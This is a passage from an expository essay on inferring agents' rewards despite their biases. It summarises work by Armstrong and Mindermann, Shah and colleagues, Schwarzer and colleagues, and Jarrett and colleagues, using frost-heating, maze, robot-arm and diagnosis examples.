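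The observer can also look for tasks in which the reward is known. Suppose a company pays the grower to look after another orchard, and the contract makes a night of heating cost 0.4 of the bonus for saving the crop. If the grower starts heating there at a forecast of 0.2, the grower acts as if the forecast were twice as high. The grower starts heating their own orchard at 0.25, so c is 0.5. This inference assumes that the grower cares only about the money in the contract and plans the same way in both orchards.

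Rawat and Rust mention 2024 work that uses several agents instead. Observing experts who plan different distances ahead can reveal both their rewards and their discount factors.

People's own reports are another source. If a grower says "I should have lit the heaters", an observer who assumes that stated regret is accurate has a reason to treat last night's choice as a mistake. A second essay, *Normative assumptions*, extends this idea to other things people say about their values, but warns that people lie, mislead and leave things out. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that changing the order of questions changes how people assess their own values.

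If the agent is a computer program, the observer may be able to look inside it. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player, Alice, who has a very strong hand and calls a bet against Bob, who is playing with great confidence. Alice may want to win money, and have worked out from the cards that Bob's hand is probably weaker. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have inferred from his confidence that his hand is better. Her call fits both explanations, even though the two rewards are exact opposites. The observer could tell which explanation is right by checking whether Alice's program calculates her chance of winning from the cards or from Bob's manner. This works only if the observer knows what the program's variables stand for, and it would be much harder with a human brain.

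### Learning the bias from examples

Rohin Shah introduced Armstrong's *Humans can be assigned any values whatsoever…*, a forum version of the argument, by saying that machine learning could not learn biases and rewards at the same time "without more assumptions." In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) then tested which assumptions would be enough in practice.

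Their example is a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline. The student probably underestimated the work. An observer who instead assumes the student gives too much weight to immediate rewards might conclude the student enjoys writing all night. A machine acting on that conclusion might try to help by deleting the draft so that the student could enjoy writing it again.

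Shah and colleagues assumed that an agent plans in the same way across similar tasks. This still allows the reversed explanation, so they added one of two assumptions. Under the first, the observer knows the agent's rewards in some tasks. A neural network learns to predict the agent's policy from those rewards, and so models the agent's planner. The observer then holds the network fixed and adjusts the unknown rewards in the other tasks until the network reproduces the agent's policies.

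In the second setting, the observer knows none of the rewards but assumes the agent is close to optimal. The observer first trains the planner network to imitate simulated optimal agents, then adjusts the planner and the rewards together to fit the real agent.

The tasks were random mazes on a 14-by-14 grid, with rewards on seven squares. The reward depended only on the square, so it could not simply reward whatever move the agent made. Shah and colleagues simulated an optimal agent and five biased ones. Two discounted the future hyperbolically, one planned only a few steps ahead, and two were over- or underconfident about where their moves would take them. Each agent also had a version with softmax noise. In the first setting, the observer had 7,000 policies with known rewards and 1,000 with unknown rewards.

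For comparison, they trained the same kind of network on agents that were either optimal or just noisy. The table shows the percentage of the available reward that a machine obtained by planning with the inferred rewards.

| Simulated agent | Assume optimal | Assume noisy | Learn bias, some rewards known | Learn bias, agent near optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 12 | 67.0 | 79.7 | 89.5 | 86.4 |
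| Overconfident, no noise | 87.5 | 70.7 | 82.1 | 86.7 |
| Noisy, no other bias | 8.5 | 90.7 | 91.4 | 91.3 |
| Noisy naive discounter | 52.8 | 77.3 | 98.5 | 75.8 |

Learning the bias was better on average than assuming the wrong one. Assuming optimality still worked well for agents without noise, probably because a biased agent that eventually reaches the best square still reveals where that square is.

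The network lost accuracy because it only approximates planning. For the optimal agent, exact planning recovered 98.1 percent of the reward, compared with 86.9 percent for the network trained on known rewards. Shah and colleagues concluded that the loss from approximate planning outweighed the benefit of learning the bias. Their detailed results support that conclusion only for agents without noise. Exact planning did better than the network for all six of these agents, even though it wrongly treated the biased ones as optimal. For the agent whose only fault was noise, exact planning recovered 8.7 percent of the reward.

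One check by Shah and colleagues shows the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann described, where an inferred planner and reward can together predict behaviour well even though the reward is almost useless as an account of what the agent wants. When Shah and colleagues left out the initial training on optimal agents, the inferred rewards were worth only 2.6 percent of the maximum. Yet this version predicted an optimal agent's moves in new mazes with 72.4 percent accuracy, compared with 62.0 percent for the version with known rewards.

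All of these agents were simulated. Shah and colleagues acknowledge that people may also have different biases in different tasks. If so, a planner learned in one task would mislead the observer in another.

### Going straight from behaviour to rewards

An observer with enough examples may not need a model of the planner. Suppose the observer knows many growers' heating costs, and those who start heating at forecasts of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 have a c of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 respectively. A new grower who starts at 0.25 probably has a c of 0.5. The observer can infer this without knowing that the growers double their forecasts.

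Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, turned this idea into a general method. They train a neural network on recorded behaviour from tasks with known rewards to predict the reward of any state directly from the behaviour. On the mazes of Shah and colleagues, the method came close to the maximum reward for all 12 kinds of agent. Schwarzer and colleagues suggest that it did better than the earlier method because it avoids learning an approximate planner and then reversing it.

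They also tested the method on simulated robot arms. In one test, the arm was supposed to pick up an object and place it at a goal, but the demonstrations only showed it reaching towards the goal. On a scale where 0 is the starting distance from the goal and 1 is the goal, an arm trained on the inferred reward scored 0.82. An arm trained on the true reward scored 0.90, and methods that imitate the demonstrator scored 0 or less.

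Systematic errors did little harm as long as the network could reverse them. If an arm always reaches for a point at a fixed distance from the goal, the observer can still infer where the goal is. The observer can also correct for a grower who doubles every forecast, but learns little about the costs of growers who heat every night regardless.

With unlimited training data and a suitable network, the inferred reward approaches the average of the true rewards behind the observed behaviour. Schwarzer and colleagues prove that no other method does better on average. The inferred reward may still be wrong for everyone. If half of the growers who start heating at 0.25 believe the forecast and the other half double it, the method infers a c of 0.375 for all of them, while the true values are 0.25 for the first half and 0.5 for the second.

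The method also needs a lot of data. The main experiments used 1,280 tasks, with 100 demonstrations and 10,000 labelled states for each task. When the demonstrations showed the arm circling the wrong place, the pick-and-place score fell from 0.78 with this full dataset to 0.02 with 80 tasks and 100 labelled states per task. If the labels missed places the robot might explore, the inferred reward was sometimes high where it should have been low, and the robot could exploit the error.

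Most importantly, the new agent must come from the same population as the training examples. A network trained on growers who double their forecasts would overestimate the costs of growers in a valley where everyone takes the forecasts at face value. In the experiments, the simulator supplied the true rewards. To train the network on real growers, an observer would already have to know what some of them want, and Schwarzer and colleagues leave open how to estimate rewards for the training data.

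### Describing bounded behaviour within a stated family

Sometimes the observer has a good idea of what the agent should want and would rather know how the agent falls short of it. *Inverse Decision Modeling* (Jarrett, Hüyük and van der Schaar, 2021) provides a framework for this. The observer chooses a family of planners, fixes some of its parameters as a standard and infers the others from behaviour. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning is the special case in which the observer fixes everything except the reward. In the frost example, an observer who fixes c at 0.2 could say that a grower who starts heating at 0.1 acts as if frost were twice as likely as forecast.

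Jarrett and colleagues apply the framework to agents with limited capacity to process information. Their agent chooses an action a with a probability proportional to

d(a) exp(Q(a)/α),

where d(a) is a default probability, which might come from clinical guidelines. A large α means that the agent rarely departs from the default. A second parameter, β, measures optimism. The agent gives extra weight to pictures of the world in which things go well for it if β is small and positive, and to gloomy ones if β is negative. When β is very large, its beliefs are neutral. A third parameter, η, sets how strongly surprising changes of belief put the agent off.

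They tested this on simulated doctors who could keep testing a patient or give a diagnosis. Half of the patients were ill, and each test was 70 percent accurate and had a utility of −1. A correct diagnosis had a utility of 10 and a wrong one −36. A neutral doctor diagnosed the disease after three positive tests, when the chance of illness was 0.93.

Two other doctors stopped after two positive tests, when the chance is only 0.84. The first was too optimistic and read too much into each test. The second read the tests correctly but was reluctant to keep revising their beliefs. When Jarrett and colleagues inferred rewards by assuming both doctors were rational, the inferred penalty for a mistake was only 2.7 times the reward for a success for the first doctor and 2.6 times for the second. Both figures were too low, and they were too close together to reveal that the doctors had different biases.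 The new method could tell the two doctors apart when the true rewards were held fixed.

Jarrett and colleagues also analysed the records of 1,737 patients in an Alzheimer's disease study. They fixed the cost of a brain scan at 1 and the value of becoming more than 90 percent certain of a diagnosis at 2.5. The inferred β was 3.9 for all patients together, 602 for those with a genetic risk factor, 921 for women and 2,265 for people over 75. Doctors therefore seemed less optimistic about patients in these three groups, which fits the groups' known higher risk.

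But the result depends on the fixed values. Doctors who cared more about certainty when a patient was at high risk might have ordered the same scans without being less optimistic. Jarrett and colleagues present their parameters as a description of how doctors act, not how they think, and leave open which parameters an observer can identify from choices.
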